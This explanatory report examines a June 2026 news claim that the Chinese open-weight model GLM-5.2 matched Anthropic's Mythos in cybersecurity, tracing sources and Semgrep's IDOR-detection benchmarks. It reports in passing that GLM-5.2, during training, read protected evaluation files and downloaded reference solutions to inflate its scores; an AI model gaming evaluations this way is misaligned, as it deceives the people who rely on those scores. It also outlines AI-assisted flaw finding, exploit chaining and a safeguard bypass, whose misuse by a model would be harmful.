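# The June 2026 report that a Chinese open-weight model matches Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity tasks

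## The two models, the terms, and the events of June 2026

In late June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI systems had matched Mythos, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic, on some cybersecurity tasks, and the website ZeroHedge repeated the story. The story centred on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its maker, Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai), lets anyone download, run and modify. The claim held for some kinds of flaw-finding, but not for turning flaws into working attacks or carrying a long attack through a network.

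### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents it as a general-purpose model whose security skill grew out of its skill at writing and reasoning about code. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone do what they should not be able to do) that the software's developers did not know about. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without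 detecting the flaw. These claims come from Anthropic, but the maintainers of both programs have fixed these two flaws, which suggests they were real.

A model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so it set up Project Glasswing to give the people who maintain important software a head start. It gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Anthropic would wait to release models of this class more widely until safeguards could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

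By 9 June the company thought it had such safeguards, and it launched one new model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. These classifiers are separate AI systems, and when one flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and it went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic told them to expect it to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

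A newspaper that compared GLM-5.2 with "Mythos" in late June could have meant either of two models. Fable 5, the only one of the three models that outsiders could ever buy, is a poor substitute for the other two in a security test. In Anthropic's trials, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. With the ordinary settings, a tester would often be measuring Opus 4.8 without intending to.

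### GLM-5.2 and open weights

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI in Beijing in 2019, and the company has released models in its GLM series since March 2021. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing its shares in Hong Kong. These details come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

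GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses about 40 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), according to Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026). Other accounts give a total of 750 or 753 billion; SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traces the higher number to a count of what is in the published files. The model uses only some of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture of experts. In this design, most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the configuration SemiAnalysis lists, 75 of GLM-5.2's 78 layers work this way. Each of the 75 has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight, plus one that is always used. The computer must hold the whole model in memory but does only a fraction of the arithmetic, which keeps the running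 cost low for a model of this size.

GLM-5.2 reads only text and takes in up to a million tokens at once, five times the limit of its predecessor, GLM-5.1. This is useful in security work because finding a flaw often requires reading several of a program's files together. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026). Mythos 5 costs $10 and $50, and Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125. GLM-5.2 therefore costs about a seventh as much as Mythos 5 per input token and an eleventh as much per output token, but the ratio for a whole job could be quite different because models vary in how many tokens they use.

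Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a coding model at release. The company reported a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model must complete through a computer's command line, compared with 85.0 for Opus 4.8. It gave no results on cybersecurity benchmarks, as CAISI noted, so the comparison with Mythos came from other people. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, with overall abilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

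"Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's parameters, also called weights. Z.ai released its model's weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code, explains in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) that people can therefore run the model on their own machines, inspect it, and train it further. Semgrep also warns against calling open-weight models open source, because their developers generally keep the training data and much of the training process private.

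Releasing a model's weights matters for security because the developer gives up control over how the model is used. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can strip out an open-weight model's safety controls and run it without a commercial provider. No one can then read the logs or close an account, and Z.ai cannot recall copies already downloaded. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Mythos models private. Customers use the models through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, and Anthropic can cut them off.

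Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but running it takes powerful hardware. The files total 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). CAISI ran a compressed version and still used Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 data-centre processors. A hobbyist's laptop can't match that hardware, but a company, a government or a criminal group could rent it.

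### Detecting a flaw, exploiting it, and attacking a network

Most of the confusion over the June report comes from treating three different abilities as one. A clinic's website might show each patient their medical record at an address ending in the patient's number. The code reads the number and returns the record without checking whether it belongs to the person asking. This kind of flaw is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Semgrep used IDORs to test GLM-5.2 and illustrates them with a few lines of code that do almost the same thing.

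Detection means reading the clinic's code and reporting that the check is missing, without breaking in. The missing check is hard to spot because no single line looks dangerous. The model can fail by overlooking the flaw or by flagging pages that are fine.

An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. For the clinic, it would be a short script that logs in as an ordinary patient, counts upwards through the numbers and saves every record it receives. A student could write it in an afternoon. Many other flaws are much harder to exploit. A bug that makes a program crash does not by itself give an attacker control of the machine, and getting from the crash to control can take most of the effort. The OpenBSD flaw allowed a crash. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview chained together several vulnerabilities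 it had found so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the computer. A model might be excellent at spotting missing checks on clinic websites but unable to build an exploit like that, and a benchmark made up of IDORs would not test for it.

The last ability is carrying an attack through a network. Suppose one of the stolen records belongs to the clinic's system administrator and contains enough to reset a password. The attacker gets into the web server, finds credentials there for a second machine, moves to it, and eventually reaches the database with every patient's billing details. Anthropic calls this kind of work "agentic hacking", which includes scouting the network and moving from machine to machine as well as finding exploits.

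Each step depends on the one before it, so a modest difference in skill at single steps can become a very large difference in finished attacks. An attacker who succeeds at 95% of steps, with no retries, will complete a chain of 32 steps about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%. The 32 steps come from a simulated attack that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to test Mythos Preview. The model completed 22 of them on average, according to the security company ZeroFox (2026). Real attackers can retry and work around obstacles, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it explains why a model's score on a page of code is not enough to predict its performance on a network.

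Nearly every number in the debate also depends on the harness, the software around a model. A model on its own turns text into text. The harness controls what the model sees, gives it tools, reads its output and keeps it going through a task. One harness for the clinic's website might list every page of the site, pull out the code behind each, and ask the model page by page whether an ownership check is missing. A simpler one would give the model the whole codebase with a single instruction to look for IDORs. The same model can perform far better in the first harness than in the second. Testing two models in different harnesses therefore also measures the harnesses, which is why Semgrep says its own results are not a like-for-like comparison of raw model ability.

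### What happened in June

GLM-5.2 came out just as Anthropic's best models became unavailable. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching both off for all customers. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered it too minor to justify the order. The company's other models stayed available. Going by the statement's wording, these would include Mythos Preview for those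 who already had access.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service the next day, Saturday 13 June, and published the weights on Tuesday 16 June. The model drew widespread attention a few days later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), from 23 June, describes a weekend of excitement online over a free model that could keep up with Opus 4.8 on agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools). Semgrep had published its IDOR results on 22 June. Throughout this period, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline while officials in Washington debated how to let them back.

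On Friday 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go back to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the group at around 100 organisations.

*New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) suggests that the Journal's story came out that same Friday. Other outlets repeated it between 27 and 29 June, including Slashdot, which posted *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* on 28 June. Readers therefore read that China had caught up with Mythos while most of Anthropic's customers could not use its newest models.

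The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July. Mythos 5 was back only for the US organisations approved on 26 June, although news reports described both models as returning. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out this restriction and says that talks about the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, were continuing. CAISI's assessment, which put GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview through the same tests, is dated 8 July, so journalists writing in the last days of June did not have it.

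## What the report said and what each claim rested on

ZeroHedge repeated a Wall Street Journal story by Robert McMillan, Raffaele Huang and Amrith Ramkumar and drew a conclusion about American policy from it. ZeroHedge ran no tests of GLM-5.2, and the Journal's reporters cited none of their own. The reporters relied on a security company's blog post, unnamed researchers, and a Chinese company's statements about its own product.

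OODA Loop's news brief *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* (2026) uses the Journal's headline as its title and reproduces the story's opening paragraph and subheading. The subheading described a fear that Washington was giving Beijing an advantage in cyberwarfare by clamping down on American AI. There is no sign that the Journal later corrected the story. The long extracts on Slashdot match OODA Loop's wording, and neither site attached a correction.

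### What the Journal's sources had tested

The story opens with its broadest claim, that Chinese AI systems "have matched the performance of Anthropic's powerful model Mythos in some cybersecurity ...". The reporters gave no source for this claim and did not say whether they meant Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. A "scenario" could be a benchmark, a type of flaw or a single demonstration. In the next sentence, they reported more specifically that security researchers had said GLM-5.2 could match "the latest U.S. models" at finding security bugs, though it lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in other tasks. The two sentences amount to a claim about finding bugs only when read together.

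The claim that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 is the easiest to trace, because the Journal's reporters named Semgrep as the source and Semgrep had published its method. Semgrep asked several models to find insecure direct object references (IDORs) in open-source applications, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. The reporters cited "some benchmarking tests", but Semgrep had reported only one, on a single kind of flaw, and warned that the result came from "one task, one dataset, one run". The plural may come from Semgrep's title, which says GLM-5.2 beat Claude "in our Cyber Benchmarks".

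Semgrep did not test Mythos. The name appears only in the title, *We have Mythos at Home*, which plays on an old internet joke in which a child asks for something in a shop, the parent says they have it at home, and the version at home is much worse. A reader who saw only the title and the ranking could easily think Semgrep had compared the two models. Semgrep concluded only that one open-weight model had caught up "on this task, under these conditions", and rejected the broader reading that open-weight models in general had.

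The story's case that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos depends mostly on one sentence, the only one that supports a direct comparison. The reporters wrote that, according to researchers, both Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs "when given further instructions". They did not name the researchers, describe the instructions or give a score, so this sentence is also the hardest to check.

One possible source is Niels Provos, who used to lead security teams at Google and Stripe. The Journal quotes him elsewhere in the story, criticising American restrictions. In April, his *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* described a workflow that guides a model through a search for vulnerabilities. He reported using it to reproduce the kind of finding Anthropic had publicised and to discover new zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. He argued that the ability came from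 the software directing the model as well as from the model itself, which is close to what the Journal's unnamed researchers reportedly found. But the models he named were Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1. He could have repeated the work with newer models and told the reporters about it, but nothing public confirms that.

Other security companies had made similar arguments that spring. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to try to rediscover flaws from Anthropic's announcement. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that the lasting advantage lies in the system around a model and the security expertise built into that system. Like Provos's work, both came out before GLM-5.2 existed, so none of the three can be the source of the Journal's sentence as worded.

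The dates also limit how the unnamed researchers could have compared the models. Mythos 5 went offline the day before GLM-5.2 came out and stayed offline until around the time the Journal published its story, so in practice no outside researcher could have run the two side by side for the story. Someone at one of Anthropic's partner organisations might have used Mythos Preview, but anyone else had to test GLM-5.2 on flaws that Anthropic had already made public, as the researchers in April did. Such a test shows whether a model can find flaws that Mythos found first, but not how many other flaws Mythos would find in the same code that the model would miss.

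It is also odd that the sentence includes Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had been selling to the public since May. If Opus 4.8 can match Mythos with the right instructions, the finding is mostly about what good instructions can do and gives little reason to think that China in particular has caught up.

Tulongfeng, the other Chinese system in the story, has even less evidence behind it. 360 Security Technology, a cybersecurity company also known as Qihoo 360, released this bug-finding tool on 24 June and said it was comparable to Mythos at finding bugs. NDTV reported that 360 launched it alongside a second tool, Yitianzhen, for defence and incident response, and called Tulongfeng China's equivalent of Mythos. VUB's *Chinese cybersecurity vendor Qihoo 360 claims it’s built an AI bug-finder* (2026) gives the claim as "better than" Mythos rather than "comparable". None of these accounts includes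 a test result. The company's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, told a conference in Beijing that a weapon of this kind "can't remain solely in American hands", which explains why 360 wanted such a tool but isn't evidence of how well it works.

The reporters also wrote that the overall gap between American and Chinese models had "narrowed significantly". They quoted Lior Div, chief executive of the security company 7AI, who thought China was continuing to narrow it. They added that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models, but a cheap, capable coding model could rank that high without being good at security. CAISI's tests in July gave a rough measure of the gap in cybersecurity. They placed GLM-5.2's ability near that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, about four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

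### How the wording changed

Seven outlets had picked up the story by 28 June, according to PULSE's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* (2026), an automated tally of news coverage. Most had no new evidence, but their versions differ from the Journal's in important ways.

Some retellings dropped the qualifier "some scenarios". NDTV wrote without it that GLM-5.2 had shown it could match Mythos, and Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) opens by saying that China "has finally caught up with Mythos on cybersecurity". Both articles later mention the detection of flaws, so a reader could still work out the narrower claim. ChinaTechNews, in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), was more precise than the original because it specified parity "in some bug-finding scenarios", though its headline was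 as sweeping as the Journal's.

A less obvious change was to the "other tasks" in which GLM-5.2 lagged, which the Journal's sentence does not name. The Verge's *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity* called them "other, more general tasks". Tech.co wrote of "general areas", and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, an article for the security publication SecureWorld, wrote of "broad, general-purpose reasoning". These versions imply that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at security and trails it at everyday work. However, its main weakness turned out to be in security tasks, namely building exploits and moving through a network, where the difference from Mythos was large.

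The largest change was in who was credited with the claim. The Verge's headline attributes it to Z.ai, but the article's first sentence credits "some researchers". Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* attributes it to the company in both the headline and the opening sentence, although the rest of its material on GLM-5.2 and Mythos comes from the Journal, which had credited researchers. In Kyrgyzstan, 24.KG's *Китайский ИИ теперь не уступает Anthropic в вопросах кибербезопасности* reported that the company claimed results comparable to Claude Mythos 5 specifically. Sivesind, without giving a source, likewise wrote that Zhipu had claimed broader parity with Mythos on other bug-finding benchmarks, and added that nobody had independently verified some of those claims.

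Z.ai's own release material does not claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos on cybersecurity, and the company published no cybersecurity scores that could have supported such a claim. Its repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, compares the model with its rivals on coding and does not mention cybersecurity. In its release post, as CAISI quotes it, Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which is slightly below a model Anthropic was already selling to the public. The nearest thing to hacking in the release notes is an admission, which Semgrep pointed out, that during training GLM-5.2 sometimes read protected evaluation files or downloaded reference solutions to raise its score, and did so more than its predecessor.

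The company's founder, Tang, did not talk as if his models had already caught up, either. In June Elon Musk predicted that China would not match Fable 5 until the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied on X that it "won't take that long", according to a later Journal article on To Vima. The exchange was about overall ability, so Tang could still have privately believed that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding bugs, though his reply would have been a natural place to say so.

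Z.ai did make the claim in August, about seven weeks after the inaccurate headlines in The Verge and Mint, but for a different model. The same Journal article reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and said it matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. This time it published scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) lists results on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, and on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits.

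Retellings also stopped treating the unnamed researchers as a separate source. The Journal's sentence about further instructions comes straight after its sentence about Semgrep. Mint kept that order but wrote that "the researchers" had also found the match with Mythos, which makes them sound like Semgrep's staff. The Geek's Russian retelling, *Китайская ИИ-модель GLM-5.2 догнала Mythos в тестах кибербезопасности*, explicitly cites Semgrep's data for the claim that GLM-5.2 could approach Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with special instructions. Semgrep had tested neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5. Fable 5 is also a strange addition, since its classifiers route many security requests to Opus 4.8.

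Sivesind then counted the same evidence twice. He wrote that Semgrep's testing and the Journal's reporting had "converged" on the finding that GLM-5.2 performs in roughly the same range as Mythos. But Semgrep was one of the Journal's sources, so the two were not independent, and Semgrep's test could not have produced a finding about Mythos. The only remaining support for the finding is the sentence from the unnamed researchers.

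A more careful version of the claim was possible with the evidence public at the time. Before the Journal's story came out, Axios had reported on GLM-5.2 and hacking, citing separate security evaluations by Semgrep and by Graphistry, a data-analysis company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (29 June 2026) reviewed the same two evaluations and concluded that they supported a narrow claim about helping with security analysis, but not broad parity with Mythos in generating exploits or in finding unknown flaws without help.

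### The objections to the headline and to the text

The most detailed criticism of the story came from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, he went through the story passage by passage and called its headline false and the story itself heavily misleading.

His main argument is that Mythos is unusual because it can find vulnerabilities on its own, at scale, and then combine several into a working exploit. He thinks GLM-5.2, like Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cannot do this at anything like the same level of difficulty. Many models can recognise a given vulnerability, he wrote, if someone gives them enough resources and points them at the right piece of code. For the clinic's website, that would mean showing a model the one page of code with the missing ownership check and asking what is wrong with it. Answering correctly demonstrates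 much less ability than starting with the clinic's entire system and extracting the patient records.

If he is right about that, the sentence about further instructions has little bearing on why Anthropic restricted Mythos. He thought the claim that Opus 4.8 matches Mythos was even more obviously false than the claim about GLM-5.2. He also doubted that GLM-5.2 equals Mythos at finding bugs in practice, but he cited no test comparing the two. CAISI's July results did support his view about exploits.

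Mowshowitz also disputed the story's account of the trend. He agreed that the gap shrank on the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, because the model was considerably better than earlier Chinese models. But a gap measured this way narrows a little with each Chinese release and widens again with each American one. He thought that, before GLM-5.2, the gap had grown since early 2025, when the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, set off an earlier round of headlines about China catching up. Lior Div had said the gap keeps getting smaller, which Mowshowitz called simply incorrect. Neither the story nor Mowshowitz gave a series of measurements that would settle the matter. Mowshowitz accepted that 360 had probably made the claim about Tulongfeng, but asked why anyone should believe it.

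The story's opening sentence covers only "some cybersecurity scenarios", and he conceded that it was technically true, although he thought those scenarios could be called "the easy ones". The reporters also wrote in the same paragraph that GLM-5.2 lagged in other tasks, named Semgrep, and made it clear that the claim about Tulongfeng came from the company selling it. Bug-finding was a relevant comparison because Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview to the public largely through the flaws it had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. A free model that could find similar flaws, even with help, was therefore news.

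The headline claimed more than the text did. It referred to "China" instead of one company's model, "Anthropic" instead of one of Anthropic's models, and "cybersecurity" instead of finding bugs. It also said the development was already "resetting" the race, while the text called it "poised to reset" the race. Mowshowitz cited an earlier Journal headline, from 4 June, about Anthropic urging a global pause in AI development. He wrote that Anthropic had stopped well short of that, but that the article itself was fine. He thought the GLM-5.2 story was worse because, in his view, the text misled readers too.

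Whether the sentence about "bug-finding ability" was fair depends on what "further instructions" meant. If the researchers told GLM-5.2 which file to read, "bug-finding ability" was the wrong name for what they measured, since knowing where to look is a large part of finding a bug. If they gave it only a general search procedure, and it then found as many real flaws in unfamiliar code as Mythos did, the sentence was fair and Mowshowitz was wrong about that part. The reporters' readers could not tell which had happened, and the words "some cybersecurity scenarios" in the opening sentence do not make up for that.

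Many ordinary users objected to things the report had not claimed. One Slashdot commenter had asked GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 to program the same mathematical computation. GLM-5.2's code took more than 45 minutes to run, compared with about 15 seconds for Opus 4.8's. Others wrote that the model was good but not at the level of Opus. These users had tried the model for a week or two and were complaining about general coding, but the Journal had already said that GLM-5.2 was behind in other tasks.

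## Tests of finding one kind of flaw in source code

Semgrep's IDOR test is the only published experiment that the Journal's reporters named. The company tested GLM-5.2 again in July and August, and on 25 August it published its first score for Mythos, which was slightly lower than GLM-5.2's. But Semgrep had tested the two models in such different ways that the scores give little reason to think they are equally good at finding flaws.

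### A missing check in code

The page on the clinic's website that shows patients their records might look like this in Python, using the web framework Flask:

```python
@app.route("/patients/<int:patient_id>")
@login_required
def show_record(patient_id):
    patient = Patient.query.get_or_404(patient_id)
    return jsonify(patient.to_dict())
```

The first line ties the function to a web address, and the second turns away anyone who has not logged in. The function then fetches the matching record and sends it back, without comparing the number in the address with the identity of the person asking. Two more lines before the record goes out would fix it:

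```python
    if current_user.patient_id != patient_id:
        abort(403)
```

Many other flaws involve code that a tool can search for. To find places where an attacker could slip commands into a database, for example, a tool can trace whether text typed by users ends up inside a database command. An IDOR is a missing check, so it gives a tool nothing similar to trace. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the check can also take many forms. It might be a comparison like the one above, a database query that returns only the user's own rows, or a permission rule in another file that runs before the function does. A tool has to be able to recognise all of these forms before it can conclude that the check is missing.

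In the harder cases, the code checks the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic keeps patients' letters in folders, and a patient asks to delete letter 98 from folder 12. The website confirms that folder 12 belongs to the patient and deletes letter 98, without confirming that letter 98 is in folder 12. By naming their own folder, patients can delete anyone's letters. Yang and colleagues built a detector for flaws of this general kind and found 112 new ones in popular open-source applications. In 40 of them the application made no check, and in 41 it checked the wrong object.

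Models are much better at judging a suspicious piece of code than at finding it in a large application. Yang and colleagues also had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, check one endpoint at a time, using a DeepSeek model. An endpoint is a function that answers a particular kind of web request. The agents flagged 92% and 97% of the endpoints with known flaws, but they also flagged 12% and 23% of the same endpoints after developers had fixed them. In Semgrep's tests, where a model has to search whole applications, GLM-5.2 found between 16% and 24% of the flaws in the rounds for which the company published that figure. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the flaws and models differ, but the gap is wide enough that most of the difficulty is probably in knowing where to look.

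### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the clinic's software contains 20 IDORs. A model reports 10, and 7 of them are real. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Its recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports, is 7 out of 20, or 35%. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.70 × 0.35) ÷ (0.70 + 0.35) ≈ 0.47

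An ordinary average would give 52.5%. A model that correctly reports one of 20 flaws and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%, which also average 52.5%, but its F1 is less than 10%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a good F1 by reporting only the most certain flaws or by reporting everything.

When Semgrep gives models only a prompt, their precision is usually between 70% and 90% and their recall is far lower, so their F1 scores mostly reflect how many flaws they miss. That is a sensible measure for a company checking its own code, but it matters less to an attacker, who may need only one real flaw.

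### The June result

In June, Semgrep gave each model real open-source applications and the same prompt, which explained what IDORs look like and suggested a way to search for them. GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39%. Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% in a table row labelled "Opus 4.8/4.7". The other open-weight models scored much lower than GLM-5.2, with MiniMax M3 at 23% and Kimi K2.7 Code at 22%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per real flaw found.

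The post's text gives Claude Code's score as 32%, which is not in its table. The average of 37% and 28% is close to that and may be the source. GLM-5.2's lead was therefore 2, 7 or 11 points, depending on the Claude score used. The Journal's claim was about Opus 4.8, so the relevant score is 28%, though that row of the table also covers Opus 4.7.

The models had the same prompt but different harnesses, although Semgrep wrote that they had "the same minimal prompt and harness". GLM-5.2 ran in a simple harness made with Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, while Claude ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, which has its own tools and way of working through a codebase. For GPT-5.5, the published table lists the harness as "Codex (Katie assumes, does not know)". The post was a quick write-up of a surprising result from a single run.

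A month later, Semgrep published a cleaner comparison, *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026). The company says that this time every model got the same prompt and the same minimal harness, and that a program scored the results by fixed rules. GLM-5.2 scored 34.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%. GLM-5.2 found slightly more of the flaws (23.8% against 21.0%) but raised slightly more false alarms (its precision was 86.3%, against 91.0%).

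GLM-5.2's F1 in that table doesn't match its precision of 86.3% and recall of 23.8%, which should give about 37%. The other models' F1 scores match their precision and recall to within half a point. Semgrep may have averaged GLM-5.2's results differently or made a mistake. GLM-5.2 was either level with Opus 4.8 or about three points ahead, so the 11-point lead in June was probably due in large part to the different harnesses, chance, or both. The Journal's narrower claim still held up reasonably well, because on this benchmark a model that anyone can download did at least as well as the best Claude model for security work that was on general sale in June.

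### Whether the models understood the flaws they found

A model might score well because it saw the benchmark's applications during training and remembers where the flaws are, or because it flags any code that resembles a textbook example. Z.ai's admission that GLM-5.2 had looked up answers during training made it reasonable to worry about such shortcuts. In July, Semgrep tested for them in *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), using the most difficult of its four repositories (collections of a project's code). That repository contains 27 real IDORs, and each model scanned it five times.

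One check was to repair a flaw the model had found and scan the code again. On the clinic's website, that would mean adding the two missing lines. A model that had analyzed the flaw correctly should stop reporting it, while one relying on memorization would probably report it again. Every model got the maximum score of 1 on this check.

The researchers also replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, so that a function called `get_file_by_id` might become `mv8`. This doesn't remove the flaw, so a model that follows the logic should still find it. Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, GLM-5.2 scored 0.85 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.78. These scores are imprecise because there were so few findings to test, and the range given for GLM-5.2 is 0.61 to 1.0.

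Another check used safe code that looks flawed. One example was a function that deletes an item by its number without checking who owns it, which is safe because only administrators can call the function. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 1, meaning they did not flag the safe code.

The models differed most in how consistently they found the same flaws across five scans. Opus 4.8 scored 0.95 for stability and GLM-5.2 scored 0.63. These scores match the share of flaws found in an average scan divided by the share found in at least one of the five. Both models found about 14% of the flaws in an average scan. Over five scans, Opus 4.8 found 4 different flaws, almost the same ones each time, while GLM-5.2 found 6, some of which appeared in only one or two scans. A single scan with GLM-5.2 would therefore give a less predictable result, but five scans would find more flaws than five with Opus 4.8.

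All the models missed most of the 27 flaws. Four flaws appeared in every model's results, another four in only some, and the remaining 19 in none. Together, the five models found only one more flaw than the best model, Kimi K2.7, found alone. In about half of the missed cases, the necessary check could have been in any of several places along the path of a request, so a model had to follow the code through many functions. The other half are harder to explain. The models found every IDOR in the code for downloading files but missed flaws with the same structure in the code for documents, prompts and tools.

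Semgrep suggests that the models had learned the textbook case, because insecure file downloads appear in every tutorial. This seems to conflict with its conclusion that none of the models was simply matching patterns, but both can be true because the repair test covers only flaws that a model has already found. The test is good evidence that GLM-5.2 understood why the file downloads were unsafe. It can't show why the same model missed the same mistake a few files away, and Semgrep acknowledges that the test provides no evidence about the 70% of flaws that every model missed.

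They also tested GLM-5.2 on server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in the same repository, which let an attacker trick a server into sending requests to an address the attacker chooses. Across all scans, it found 5.6% of the SSRF flaws, compared with 22% of the IDOR flaws, and its stability was half as high. They published no SSRF scores for other models, so the drop could reflect a weakness in GLM-5.2 or a harder task. Either way, GLM-5.2's IDOR score was a poor predictor of how many SSRF flaws it would find.

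### The first test with Mythos

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) has the comparison that was missing in June. The company does not say which Mythos it tested, but it was almost certainly Mythos 5. Four days earlier, in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic had announced that its scanning product, Claude Security, would now run on that model. These are some of the scores:

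| Model | Where it ran | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Anthropic's scanner | 80.0% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Semgrep's prompt | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Semgrep's prompt | 71.3% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's prompt | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| Opus 5 | Semgrep's prompt | 76.5% | 38.2% | 51.0% |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos on both precision and recall, and Semgrep concluded that "open weight is competitive with Mythos today". GLM-5.3, the newer model that Z.ai said matched Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, did worse than both GLM-5.2 and Mythos.

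However, the difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos is tiny. Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws. Semgrep gives no such count for GLM-5.2, but the model's run cost $4.29, or $0.23 per real flaw, which implies about 19 flaws. If 19 of its 23 reports were correct, its precision would be 82.6%, as published. But its recall of 16.0% fits 19 flaws out of 119, not 144. The scores for Opus 4.8 also fit a total of 119, with 17 flaws found. GLM-5.2 therefore appears to have been scored against a shorter list of flaws than Mythos. If that list included all 20 flaws Mythos found, Mythos's recall on it would be 16.8%, slightly higher than GLM-5.2's.

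Even if the published percentages are comparable, the 2.1-point lead in recall could easily be due to chance. Treating each flaw as an independent trial gives the difference a standard error of about 4.4 points.

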